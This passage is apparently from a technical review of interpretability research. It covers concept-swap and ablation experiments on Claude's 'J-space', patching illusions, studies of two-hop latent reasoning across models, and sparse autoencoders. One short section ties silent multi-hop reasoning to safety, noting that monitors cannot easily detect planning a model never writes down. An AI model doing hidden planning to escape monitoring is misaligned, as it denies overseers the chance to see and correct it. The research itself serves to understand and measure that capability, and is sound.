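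For example, if v₁ = (1, 0, 0), v₂ = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (3.6, 0.8, 5), then h = 3v₁ + v₂ + (0, 0, 5), so the coordinates are c = (3, 1). Exchanging them gives (1, 3). The patch therefore adds −2v₁ + 2v₂ = (−0.8, 1.6, 0), and the new vector is (2.8, 2.4, 5). The third component stays at 5 because it is zero in both lens vectors. Plain dot products would have given 3.6 and 2.8 instead of 3 and 1, because the two directions overlap and each dot product includes some of the other concept.

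On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and "spider" appears in the readouts of its middle layers. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "spider" for "ant" at every token position, the top answer became "6", the number of legs on an ant. They then repeated the swap on 50 two-hop prompts, drawing each replacement at random from the same category as the true intermediate. The answer implied by the replacement became the top prediction in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models tested, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

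A swap deletes the old concept and adds a new one, and adding has the larger effect. In tests on five models, *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* finds that deleting the old concept alone promoted the new answer in 4% to 5% of trials. Adding the new concept alone did so in 20% to 58%, and doing both did so in 28% to 60%.

A swap can change the answer even if the model doesn't use the intermediate result to look anything up. If the lens vector for "spider" overlaps with the one for "8", exchanging spider for ant also partly exchanges 8 for 6. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by swapping either the intermediate or the answer itself over different ranges of layers. If the intermediate swap worked only through this overlap, it should take effect at the same depth as the answer swap. It took effect earlier, by a median of about 17%, which fits a model that first identifies the animal and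 then retrieves the number. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) guards against the same problem in a model that takes images by excluding the final answer's tokens when choosing which directions to replace. In 40 multi-hop cases based on pictures of national flags, replacing the first concept could redirect the final answer, and replacing the intermediate concept as well gave better control.

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Neel Nanda, 2026), an outside review that Anthropic invited, raises a subtler alternative. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", "champagne" might activate a general direction for French things, "capital city" might activate another direction, and the sum of the two might lie close to "Paris". The model would then combine two clues in parallel without using France as the input to a second lookup. Nanda thinks this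 is unlikely for the Claude models, because if it were true, swapping France and swapping Paris should work about equally well at the same layers.

On Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 3.6 27B, however, Nanda and two collaborators found that swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate result on two-hop questions. Nanda's explanation is that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, with pairs such as France and Paris that are related in this additive way. That may be right, but successfully swapping the intermediate result is weak evidence that a model reasoned in two hops until someone has also tried swapping the answer on the same model and questions.

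Arithmetic is harder to explain as a sum of associations. On "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", 21 becomes the top J-lens readout for Opus 4.5 about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. Gurnee and colleagues then located the same steps without the lens. They averaged the model's vectors over many prompts in which the first result was 21 and over many in which it had some other value, then added the difference between the two averages to the vector at a single layer. This flipped the answer when applied at around 71% of the depth and had little or no effect well before or after that point. The same procedure worked for 42 at around 79% and for 49 only in the last few layers.

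A further test, on Sonnet 4.5, follows the same logic as He and Wu's football example. The model had to calculate (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, which has the intermediate results 21 and 42. When the researchers replaced the vector for 42 with the vector for 63, the model's top answer became 70, which is 63 + 7. When they replaced the vector for 21 instead, it became 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. Because the answer depended on which result was replaced, the vector for 63 cannot have encoded a finished answer. Replacing the inputs 4 or 17 had almost no effect, and the researchers infer that the first addition happens outside the J-space.

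Nanda found the arithmetic results especially persuasive because two independent methods identified the same layers. The multilingual tests replicated, but the attempt to reproduce the arithmetic results on Qwen failed, as did a similar experiment on planned rhymes. Nanda suggests experimenter error or a weaker model as possible reasons for the failures.

### How much of the effect goes through the J-space

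A successful swap shows that the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" can redirect the answer, but not that the model's own representation of a spider affects the answer through them. To test whether it does, Gurnee and colleagues built a representation of each intermediate without the lens. For China, for example, they averaged the residual stream over prompts that imply China through different clues and ask different questions about it, then subtracted the average over all the intermediates. They split the resulting probe direction into the part that 25 lens vectors could reconstruct, which held only about 10% to 15% of its variance, and the remainder.

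| What the researchers swapped, on 90 two-hop prompts | Answers that flipped to the new target |
|---|---|
| Lens vectors for the tokens | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Remainder of the probe | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space held at its original values | 6% |

The small part thus produced most of the effect. The last row suggests that the remainder acts mainly by causing later layers to write the new concept into the J-space, since its effect nearly vanishes when the researchers prevent that.

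Two things slightly weaken the comparison. First, the lens selects directions that tend to influence the output, which gives the J-space part some advantage, although nothing in how the lens is constructed ties "China" to the right answer for a given question. Second, holding the J-space at its original values means later layers still receive the original country. This signal may override a separate effect of the remainder on the answer, in which case 6% understates that effect.

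### What the swaps leave unchanged

An experiment with a Spanish passage most clearly shows that a model can leave a readable concept unused. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the concept "Spanish" for "French" inside Sonnet 4.5 while it carried out different tasks on the passage. The model then identified the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence that the researchers had inserted. Across eight passages, "Spanish" or its equivalent appeared in the readouts about equally often for every task, so the readouts alone gave no reason to expect the swap to affect some tasks and not others.

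Line wrapping gives a slightly different result. To continue a text with lines of even width, a model has to track how many characters a line contains. In one example the count was 46. While the model was just continuing the text, no numbers appeared in the readouts, and a swap that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line break. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. When it was asked only for the first letter of the count, the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S". The model evidently has the count in some form in all three cases, but it uses the J-space version only to report the number or do something further with it. The pattern held across eleven passages.

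Swaps also transfer unevenly from one kind of fact to another. If "France" in the J-space is a general-purpose input, replacing it with "China" should change the answer to any question about the country. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) does report one example of this, in which the same edit changed the answers to four questions to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. Anthropic argues that if the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, the edit should have affected at most one answer.

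In the full experiment, which covered countries, months, animals and number words, only 76 of 192 swaps put the right new answer first. Countries succeeded in 42 of 48 trials and number words in none. Doubling the size of the change raised the total to 101. The failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens, so the model may compute with small numbers elsewhere, or the lens may have the wrong direction for them. A failed swap therefore can't establish that the model skips a step. Swaps can also fail when the tokenizer splits a name. Swapping the lens vectors for the first fragments of "Tchaikovsky" and "Beethoven" did not change the model's answer about a composer's nationality, but swapping vectors built for the whole names did.

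### Removing the J-space

Swaps test one concept at a time. To see what depends on the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every token position. They made the ablation lighter or heavier by varying the range of layers. They spared the vectors for the ten most likely next words so that the ablation wouldn't simply stop the model from saying its answer.

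Heavy ablation reduced two-hop accuracy from nearly perfect to nearly zero. It barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and extracting answers from a passage, but performance on translation, summarisation, trivia questions and sonnets fell well below that of the intact Haiku 4.5. Most of the tasks that got worse are not chains of factual lookups, so the ablation doesn't isolate multi-step reasoning. The researchers describe the affected tasks more broadly, as ones that depend on content the model has inferred from context.

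The comparison most relevant to written reasoning uses GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. The ablation reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this to mean that writing the steps reduces the need to hold them in the J-space. Part of the gap could also come from the design of the ablation, which exempts the model's most likely next tokens. Just before the model writes an intermediate result such as 42, that number is among those tokens, so the ablation leaves it intact. When the model answers directly, it is never about to write 42, so the exemption doesn't apply.

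An ablation with little effect is harder to interpret, because other parts of the network may make up for the loss. Earlier studies found that when researchers delete one component, others seem to take over, which is called self-repair. He and Wu gave one of their networks a second route between modules. Zeroing the first route suggested that it was almost unnecessary, but copied messages showed that the network was using it.

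Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of this compensation is a graded response to a changed signal rather than a backup triggered by damage. They studied four models judging whether factual statements are true, and put every ablation on a scale where a neuron's value on a true statement is +1 and its value on the matching false one is −1. If those values are 8 and 2, the midpoint of 5 is 0 on the scale, and setting the neuron to zero corresponds to about −1.67. Zeroing the neuron therefore pushes it beyond its value for false instead of just removing its signal. When they changed the signal in measured amounts, 68 of 81 downstream directions responded roughly linearly, with no threshold at which a backup switched on.

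Of those 68, 52 were counterweights, which oppose the signal even in the normal model. In Google's Gemma-2-9B, one such neuron went from lowering the score for the correct verdict by 2.1 to raising it by 3.9 as the researchers reversed the upstream signal. Weakening the signal also weakens the opposition, which can be mistaken for repair. The experiments concern true-or-false verdicts, so we don't yet know how strongly counterweights act on bridge entities. If they oppose bridge entities too, the effect of ablating one would understate how much the model relies on it.

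The effect of an ablation can also depend on the question. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 sentences that imply a concept, such as a sentence about croissants and the Louvre to imply France. Removing "France" from the early part of the J-space's range hardly affected how well the model could name the country. But when asked to name a country that the sentence did not describe, the model was about five times as likely to say "France" after the same ablation. A researcher who had tried only the first question would have concluded that the model did not use the early representation.

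### Effects that the intervention creates

An edited vector may be one that the network never produces on its own. In the worked example above, doubling the swap gives the coordinates (−1, 5), a negative amount of spider and more ant than the original amount of spider. Later layers have not been trained on such inputs, so their response may not reveal much about ordinary runs. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite work by Grant and colleagues showing that interventions can push a network outside its normal range and activate otherwise hidden pathways. Nanda adds that errors in the lens matter more for interventions than for reading. An ablation along a slightly wrong direction removes only a fraction of the concept, and pushing harder to compensate also amplifies the error.

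Makelov and colleagues (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching part of a vector can mislead even when the copied values come from a real run. Their example is a network with three hidden neurons. The first and third equal the input, and the second is always 0. The output is the third neuron plus twice the second, so the first has no influence. An input of 1 gives the hidden vector (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, and an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5.

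We now patch from the second input into the first, but only along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The difference between the runs is (4, 0, 4), and its part along that direction is (2, 2, 0). Adding this gives (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch reproduces the source output without changing the third neuron, which is the only one the network uses. It does so by activating the second neuron, which is inactive on every real input. Copying the whole vector would not have activated it, because the rest of the difference, (2, −2, 4), cancels the 2 on that neuron.

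Makelov and colleagues propose checks for this illusion. One is to remove the part of the direction that doesn't influence the output and repeat the patch. In the example, this leaves only the second neuron, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. A surviving effect would have been evidence against an illusion. Another check is to test whether the influential part varies across ordinary inputs.

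Wu and colleagues disputed this account in a 2024 reply, arguing that the definition of an illusion also covers explanations that are intuitive and desirable. Tanyel and Ayvaz give a more general explanation that doesn't require a dormant pathway. They prove that when a vector is split into orthogonal parts, the effects of patching each part add up to the effect of patching the whole vector, provided the changes are small. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts have a combined effect in the opposite direction. In a published experiment on sentiment, patching a single trained direction scored 109.8% on a measure where patching the whole vector scores exactly 100%.

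That direction came from distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a direction so that the patch produces the desired output. The usual training objectives always reward a larger effect, even one that exceeds the effect of patching the whole vector. Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained DAS to match the total effect. Across fourteen models, its effect just before the output then fell from far above that of the whole vector to close to it.

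The J-lens is less prone to this problem because its vectors come from averaging gradients over general text and aren't trained to make swaps succeed. Swapping along its directions could still activate a dormant pathway by accident, particularly at double strength. To check for this, one could copy the whole activation vector from a matched prompt at the same layers and positions. A swap that moved the answer further than this full copy would be suspect.

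## How two-step factual questions are worked out across the layers

In the simplest account of how a model completes "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the model takes the two hops in sequence. Early layers identify the singer as Stevie Wonder at the position of the song title. Attention then carries this result to the end of the prompt, where later layers look up his mother. If this account is right, Stevie Wonder should become readable at a lower layer than his mother's name, Lula. A model that knows both facts could also fail because it finished the first hop after the layers that could look up the second fact.

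In Claude models, swapping the bridge entity took effect at lower layers than swapping the answer, which fits this account. Most of the other evidence comes from smaller models with public weights and is mixed.

### The case for a sequence

In February 2024, Yang and colleagues tested each hop separately on Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "mother of a song's singer".

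One test of the first hop applied the logit lens at the last token of "the singer of 'Superstition'" and recorded the log probability of the first token of "Stevie Wonder". It compared this with prompts that no longer described him, because they named another song ("the singer of 'Thriller'") or used a different relation ("a plagiarist of 'Superstition'"). If a model resolves the description, the log probability should be higher on the original prompt than on the changed one. By chance, this would happen half the time. At the best layer, it happened in 71% of cases for the 7B model and 78% for the 70B model when the song changed, and in 63% and 76% when the relation changed.

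In the 7B model, the best layer for the song test was the last of the 32, whose output no other layer can use. A peak there is therefore no evidence that the model finished the first hop in time for the second. The name may still have been present earlier in a form the logit lens could not decode, since the lens works best at the last layer.

For the second hop, Yang and colleagues tested whether a stronger representation of Stevie Wonder brings the model's output closer to its output for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". If r(h) is the lens score for the bridge entity, they moved the vector in the direction that raises this score fastest,

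h(α) = h + α∇r(h),

and checked whether the similarity of the two outputs starts to rise as α increases from zero. They measured similarity by the cross-entropy between the two probability distributions, averaged over both directions, with lower cross-entropy meaning greater similarity. At the best layer, similarity rose in 64% of cases for the 7B model, 65% for the 13B and 61% for the 70B, against 50% by chance. The evidence for the second hop is thus weaker than for the first, and it doesn't improve with size. The test also records only the direction of the change, so a negligible improvement counts as much as a large one.

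Both tests succeeded together in up to 46% of cases for the 7B model, compared with 25% by chance. That rate alone does not show a connected pathway, because the tests succeeded separately in 71% and 64% of cases, and two unrelated outcomes with those success rates would coincide about 45% of the time. But the joint success rate varied widely between types of question. When the prompt asked for the national anthem of a country identified by its president, both tests succeeded in at least 66% of cases at every model size.

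Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced more of the pathway in *Hopping Too Late*. They built 82,020 two-hop questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and tested six models. They used Patchscopes instead of the logit lens, making each model generate text describing its own vectors. For questions that the models answered correctly, they recorded the first layer at which this text named the bridge entity or the answer. The table gives the average of these layers and the share of questions for which Patchscopes found the entity at any layer.

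| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity, at the end of its description | Bridge entity, at the end of the prompt | Answer, at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 8.9 (56%) | 15.3 (41%) | 16.2 (73%) |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 7.7 (49%) | 18.2 (34%) | 16.9 (71%) |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 8.9 (46%) | 14.3 (37%) | 13.5 (74%) |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 27.1 (63%) | 35.2 (46%) | 30.7 (86%) |
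| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 (75%) | 11.4 (75%) | 14.1 (80%) |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 (73%) | 12.2 (66%) | 13.5 (77%) |

In every model, the bridge entity appears at the end of its description several layers before the answer appears at the end of the prompt, as the sequential account predicts. The middle column, however, shows that in three of the four Llama models the bridge entity reaches the end of the prompt later, on average, than the answer does. This would be unexpected if the model needed the bridge entity there before it could look up the answer. But the averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't establish the order for any particular question.

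Patchscopes also makes it hard to say when a hop is complete, since the model may finish the lookup while it describes the vector.

Biran and colleagues then looked for the transfer between the two positions. They blocked attention from the end of the description to the end of the prompt, seven layers at a time, and checked whether the model still answered correctly. They also searched for the bridge entity at the end of the prompt with two kinds of readout. At least one of the three methods detected a transfer in 78% to 97% of correctly answered questions, mostly in the middle layers. Accepting any one of three signals is a lenient standard, but blocking attention is an intervention, and it would not have changed the answers of a model that ignored the description's final token.

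### Giving the model a second chance at the lower layers

Models often get a two-hop question wrong even when they answer each hop correctly on its own. Biran and colleagues suspected that in these cases the model finishes the first hop after the layers that store the fact needed for the second. For example, to complete "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is", the model needs to identify John Lennon and then recall his wife. If it identifies him only after the layers that store who his wife was, it can't use those layers to answer.

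To test this, they invented back-patching. They ran the question once and saved the vector from a high layer, such as layer 20, then ran the question again with that vector inserted at the same position in a lower layer, such as layer 5. The layers from there upwards could then use a result they would normally never receive. This corrected the answers to between 32% and 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the position.

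These figures count a question as repaired if any pair of layers works, and a 32-layer model has 496 pairs, so some successes may be luck. But luck alone would not explain the pattern in Llama 2 13B. At the end of the prompt, the successful patches came mostly from upper layers and went into lower ones, where they should help if the account is right. Biran and colleagues say that back-patching isn't a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows the right pair in advance.

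Back-patching is good evidence that many failed runs contain the information needed for a correct answer and that lower layers can use it. It's weaker evidence that a late first hop caused the failure. If a late first hop were the cause, the bridge entity should appear later in failed questions than in successful ones. In Llama 3 8B it does, at layer 11.9 on average instead of 8.9. The differences in the other models are smaller, and in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B the bridge entity appears slightly earlier when the model fails. In the Llama models, patching the end of the prompt also corrected more answers than patching the end of the description, so the second hop may more often be the cause of failure.

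### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

Two-hop questions allow only a limited test of order. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended the Patchscopes analysis to chains of up to four hops, using the public question set MQuAKE and two models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They selected questions that the model answered correctly both as a whole and hop by hop. For each question, they found the lowest layer at which Patchscopes decoded the first bridge entity at the end of the question's subject, and the lowest at which it decoded the final answer at the end of the prompt.

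In Llama 3 8B, the answer could be decoded at an earlier layer than a bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions, 46% of three-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions. Liu and colleagues call this layer-order inversion. It shouldn't happen if the model works through the steps strictly in order, since the answer depends on every bridge entity before it. The percentages cover only the questions for which Patchscopes found both entities, roughly half of them.

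On two-hop questions, Llama 3's first bridge entity and answer appear in the expected order, at layers 4.6 and 10.1 on average. On four-hop questions, the order reverses, with the answer at layer 4.2 and the bridge entity at 5.6. GPT-J keeps the expected order even with four hops, with the bridge entity at layer 5.4 and the answer at 9.5.

An answer that appears at layer 4 on a four-hop question is somewhat suspect. Liu and colleagues note that descriptions of vectors from shallow layers can be close to random and may mention a common country or city by coincidence. Because the measure takes the earliest layer where the name appears, a single chance mention can produce an inversion. When they kept only the descriptions most similar to the original question, Llama 3's average inversion on four-hop questions shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.8 or 0.2, depending on the filter.

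One explanation is that models recall many facts at once instead of one at a time. Shallow MLPs recall facts that fit the context at several token positions, and attention in deeper layers selects among them. The combination of "mother" and "Superstition" could thus make "Lula" somewhat more likely before the model has identified the singer. The apparent sequence of steps would then be the most common pattern of recall, with other patterns occurring alongside it. This explanation also suggests a different interpretation of back-patching, as a boost to the early recall of the answer.

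To test whether the early recall affects the output, Liu and colleagues added noise to the question's subject and saved the resulting activations. They then inserted these one at a time into a normal run and measured how far the probability of the correct answer fell. In GPT-J, disturbing shallow layers near the end of the prompt reduced this probability more than disturbing them at the subject, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, disturbing the end of the prompt had a much weaker effect than disturbing the subject. Llama 3, which has the clearest inversion, therefore seems to rely on its early answers less than GPT-J, which lacks it. In many of Llama 3's inversions, the answer may be readable early without producing the output.

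### Shortcuts

A model that recalls the answer early may skip the bridge entity. For example, a model that has often read "Imagine" near "Yoko Ono" can complete "The spouse of the performer of 'Imagine' is" from that association, without identifying John Lennon. Both routes give the same answer, so accuracy on such questions is weak evidence of whether the model takes two hops.

Biran and colleagues tried to filter out these cases by testing the model on each question with parts deleted. If a model still answers "Yoko Ono" to "The spouse of 'Imagine' is", it can produce the answer without the words "the performer of". If it gives that answer to "The spouse of the performer is", it may just be naming a popular person. For Llama 2 7B, this removed about 14% of the questions. The filter catches a shortcut only if it is strong enough to produce the answer by itself, so a weaker association could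 still be enough to change the answer to the full question.

A stricter test set keeps only questions whose starting point and answer never occur together in the training text. Because the model has no direct association to learn, a correct answer is much more likely to have come through the bridge entity. Few developers publish their training data, so for most models researchers can check for such co-occurrences only in other large collections of text. Some answers can also be guessed from the type of question alone. If most questions about a host country have the same answer, a model can do well without knowing which event the question refers to, so a good test set also needs varied answers.

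In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts, to ensure that the facts had never appeared together before. The models could combine an invented fact with a real one without writing out the steps, which is strong evidence that they can do two-hop reasoning internally. They failed to combine two invented facts this way, but that result is harder to generalise from because models may store facts learned in a short extra round of training differently from facts they have met many times.

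### How many hops current models can manage

The amount of reasoning that models can do silently matters for safety. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* points out that developers and monitoring systems can't easily detect dangerous planning that a model never writes down. Multi-hop questions measure one part of this ability to reason silently.

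In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt (2026) built a test from real but largely unrelated facts, with questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Texts about Nikola Tesla are unlikely to mention that element. Greenblatt also chose the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%. The model had to answer immediately. In some runs, the question was followed by the numbers from 1 to 300 as filler, which gave the model more token positions to work with but no new information.

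| Model and prompt | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, best prompt | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4, no filler | 17% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4, filler | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, no filler | 46% | 18% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, filler | 60% | 34% |

Gemini 3 Pro has no setting that turns reasoning off, so Greenblatt pre-filled the start of its reply and counted any response that came with reasoning as wrong. He puts the chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the scores at slightly under 10%.

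All the models Greenblatt tested scored at or near chance on four hops. If each additional hop multiplied accuracy by the same factor, Gemini's 60% on two hops would become 36% on three and 22% on four. Its three-hop result is close to 36%, but its four-hop result is far below 22%. A model that runs out of layers would show this kind of sudden drop, although the four-hop questions may also be harder in other ways.

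The filler results suggest that depth isn't the only limit. The filler numbers nearly doubled Gemini's accuracy on three-hop questions, although they give the model room only for more parallel work and add no sequential steps.

A separate comparison shows how much accuracy drops when a question requires one more sequential step. When Greenblatt asked for the sum of two facts, such as the atomic number of uranium and the age at which Euler died, Gemini 3 Pro was right 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 about 86%. When he asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, accuracy fell to 36% for Gemini and 7% for Claude. The two sets of questions aren't perfectly matched, because the harder one leaves out atomic numbers as starting facts, but that seems unlikely to explain so large a drop.

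Opus 4.5 did much better when the prompt contained tables of all the facts it needed. With the tables and the problem repeated several times, it correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75% of four-hop questions. Its main difficulty therefore seems to be retrieving each fact from its weights at the right moment, since it can follow a longer chain by matching text in the prompt.

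Smaller models can fail at two-step questions even when the prompt contains all the facts they need. In *Physics of Language Models*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch. Each prompt gave three birth years, such as "Ann was born in 1987", and three statements like "Bob was born in the same year as Ann". The model then had to complete "Bob was born in the year of". The other facts were distractors, so picking one of the three years at random would be right a third of the time. None of the models reliably beat that. The 8B transformers did best, at about 50%, but lost most of this advantage when 500 tokens of unrelated text surrounded the facts. Allen-Zhu recommends that training include, from an early stage, examples of reasoning over facts given in the prompt.

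Frontier models have kept improving since Greenblatt's test. Rohan Subramani (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, finds that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much better than its GPT-5.6 Sol at multi-hop questions without a chain of thought. Sol does badly on all the examples, while Astra does well on some, moderately on others and badly on the rest. Subramani picked the examples to be instructive, so they illustrate Astra's limits but can't provide an accuracy rate to compare with Greenblatt's.

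### Whether more hops use more depth

If later hops depend on earlier ones, a question with more hops should make more use of the upper layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this in Meta's Llama 3.1, mainly the 70B version, with supporting analyses of Alibaba's Qwen 3. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed the model's computation at later token positions. They then averaged the layer numbers, weighted by the size of each effect e:

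depth score = Σ(ℓ × e_ℓ) / Σe_ℓ.

For example, if skipping layers 10, 20 and 30 has effects of 3, 2 and 1, the score is (30 + 40 + 30)/6, or about 16.7. If the effects are 1, 2 and 3, the score rises to about 23.3. Csordás and colleagues computed the score on 20 MQuAKE questions for each number of hops and on 20 maths problems for each level of difficulty. The score stayed flat as the number of hops or the difficulty increased, so they found no sign that the models use extra depth to compose more steps.

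They also replaced individual vectors with an uninformative average to find out up to which layer each token matters. In an arithmetic example on the 8B model, every token, including those for the later operations, mattered until about the middle of the network and hardly at all afterwards. They describe the result for a two-hop example as "somewhat less clear".

These results count against the idea that each new hop takes up a new band of layers, but they don't rule out that the model works out the hops in order. The depth score includes only effects on later positions, so it would largely miss a second hop that happens at the end of the prompt and directly affects the next token. Both hops may also fit into the lower half of the network. In Biran and colleagues' data for Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the bridge entity first appears around layer 27 and the answer around layer 31. A model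 could work in that order and still use its upper half only to refine the probabilities of the next token, which Csordás and colleagues think is mostly what the upper half does.

The finding also doesn't apply to every transformer. When Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on maths problems, later steps of a calculation did use more depth, most clearly in a design that reuses the same layers. In the arithmetic experiments on Claude Opus 4.5, successive intermediate results emerged in the upper half of the layers, which contradicts any general rule that language models don't build on intermediate results there.

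### When separately learned facts combine

Pretrained models are trained on so much text that researchers have difficulty telling why they can combine some facts and not others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small eight-layer transformer on an invented world, so that they controlled every fact the model learned. The world had 2,000 entities, 200 relations and 40,000 single facts of the form "entity, relation, entity". They trained the model on all the single facts and on two-hop questions built from 95% of them. The remaining 5%, called isolated facts here, were not used in any of these questions.

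They then tested new two-hop questions of four kinds. The table also includes a looped version of the model, which reuses its lower layers.

| First fact | Second fact | Standard model | Looped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also seen in two-hop questions | Also seen in two-hop questions | Perfect after long training | 100% |
| Isolated | Also seen in two-hop questions | Improves late in training | 97% |
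| Also seen in two-hop questions | Isolated | Near chance | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | Near chance | 84% |

The standard model recalled the isolated facts correctly when asked about them directly. It could learn to use them as the first hop, but never as the second.

The reason is where the model stores what it learns. Suppose "Stevie Wonder, mother, Lula" appears in training only as a single fact. The name Stevie Wonder is in the input, so the lower layers can look up Lula, and the upper layers only have to pass the result to the output. In a two-hop question, the name isn't in the input, and the model first represents Stevie Wonder around layer 5. The upper layers then have to look up his mother, which they haven't been trained to do. They would have had to learn the fact if it had also served as a second hop in training.

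Zhang and colleagues tested this explanation by using a linear map to predict the final vector from the vector at layer 5. The prediction was almost perfect for single facts, as one would expect if the upper layers merely reformat a finished answer, but clearly worse for two-hop questions. They also replaced the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 with one from a different fact about the same entity. Early in training, this usually made the model answer incorrectly, but as the model learned to generalise, it increasingly answered correctly despite the swap. The model had evidently learned to represent Stevie Wonder the same way whichever description led to him.

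In the most direct test, the researchers gave only the upper layers the missing training on isolated facts, presenting each entity and relation as internal vectors instead of words. This training included no two-hop questions, but it substantially improved accuracy on the two kinds of question that the model had failed.

The looped model solves the problem without extra training data. Its upper four layers use the same weights as its lower four, so any fact stored in the lower half is available again in the upper half. This works only if the bridge entity emerges in a format that the reused layers can read. The cosine similarity between the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 and the layer-1 vector for the same entity when it appears in the input was about zero in the standard model, and looping raised it to 0.81. Back-patching sends a result to lower layers by hand, with no guarantee that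 they can read it, whereas a looped model learns to make the result readable.

Looping also helped, though less, on ordinary-language questions built from Wikidata. A Llama-style looped model answered 74% of questions with an isolated second fact and 62% of those with two isolated facts. It is less certain how well the explanation transfers to large pretrained models. Their training data combines many facts in all sorts of ways, so few of those facts are isolated in this sense. The invented questions also state the relations in the order the model uses them, whereas in "the mother of the singer of 'Superstition'", the model reads "mother" before it can identify the singer.

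Still, the explanation fits two results from larger models. Balesni, Korbak and Evans's models were trained on invented facts only in isolation, and failed to combine them. If Zhang and colleagues are right, models should be best at combining an invented fact with a real one when the real fact comes second. OpenAI has reportedly built looping into part of GPT-6 Astra, and this may also have contributed to Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, but comparing the two finished products can't separate the effect of looping from those of size and training data.

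## Sparse autoencoders, from single tokens to whole reasoning steps

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can find concepts that no researcher thought to label, which a probe cannot, and concepts that have no token of their own, which a lens cannot. It is a small separate network that learns a long list of directions from a model's activations, so that a weighted sum of a few of them approximates any given activation. If concepts are directions, some of the learned ones should match the model's own features.

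### Encoder, activation rule and decoder

An SAE has two halves, which Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write as

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and then x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The encoder turns the activation x into a list of codes f, one for each feature and most of them zero. The decoder turns the codes back into an approximation x̂. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the number of columns is the dictionary size. The activation rule σ determines which features are on. Training leaves the language model alone and adjusts the SAE's matrices and offsets to minimise

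‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f).

The first term is the reconstruction loss, and the second is a sparsity penalty weighted by λ. In the original design, σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero, and S is the sum of the codes.

Suppose the vector at the end of "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" has three numbers, (3, 4, 0.5). The SAE has four features: "Stevie Wonder" with direction (1, 0, 0), "mother" with (0, 1, 0), "song" with (0, 0, 1) and "animal" with (0, −0.6, 0.8). For simplicity, the encoder scores each feature by the dot product of the feature's direction and the vector, and the decoder has no offset.

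| Activation rule | Stevie Wonder | Mother | Song | Animal | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw scores) | 3 | 4 | 0.5 | −2 | | |
| ReLU after an offset of −1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | (2, 3, 0) | 2.25 |
| TopK, with k = 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | (3, 4, 0) | 0.25 |
| JumpReLU, with threshold 1 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | (3, 4, 0) | 0.25 |

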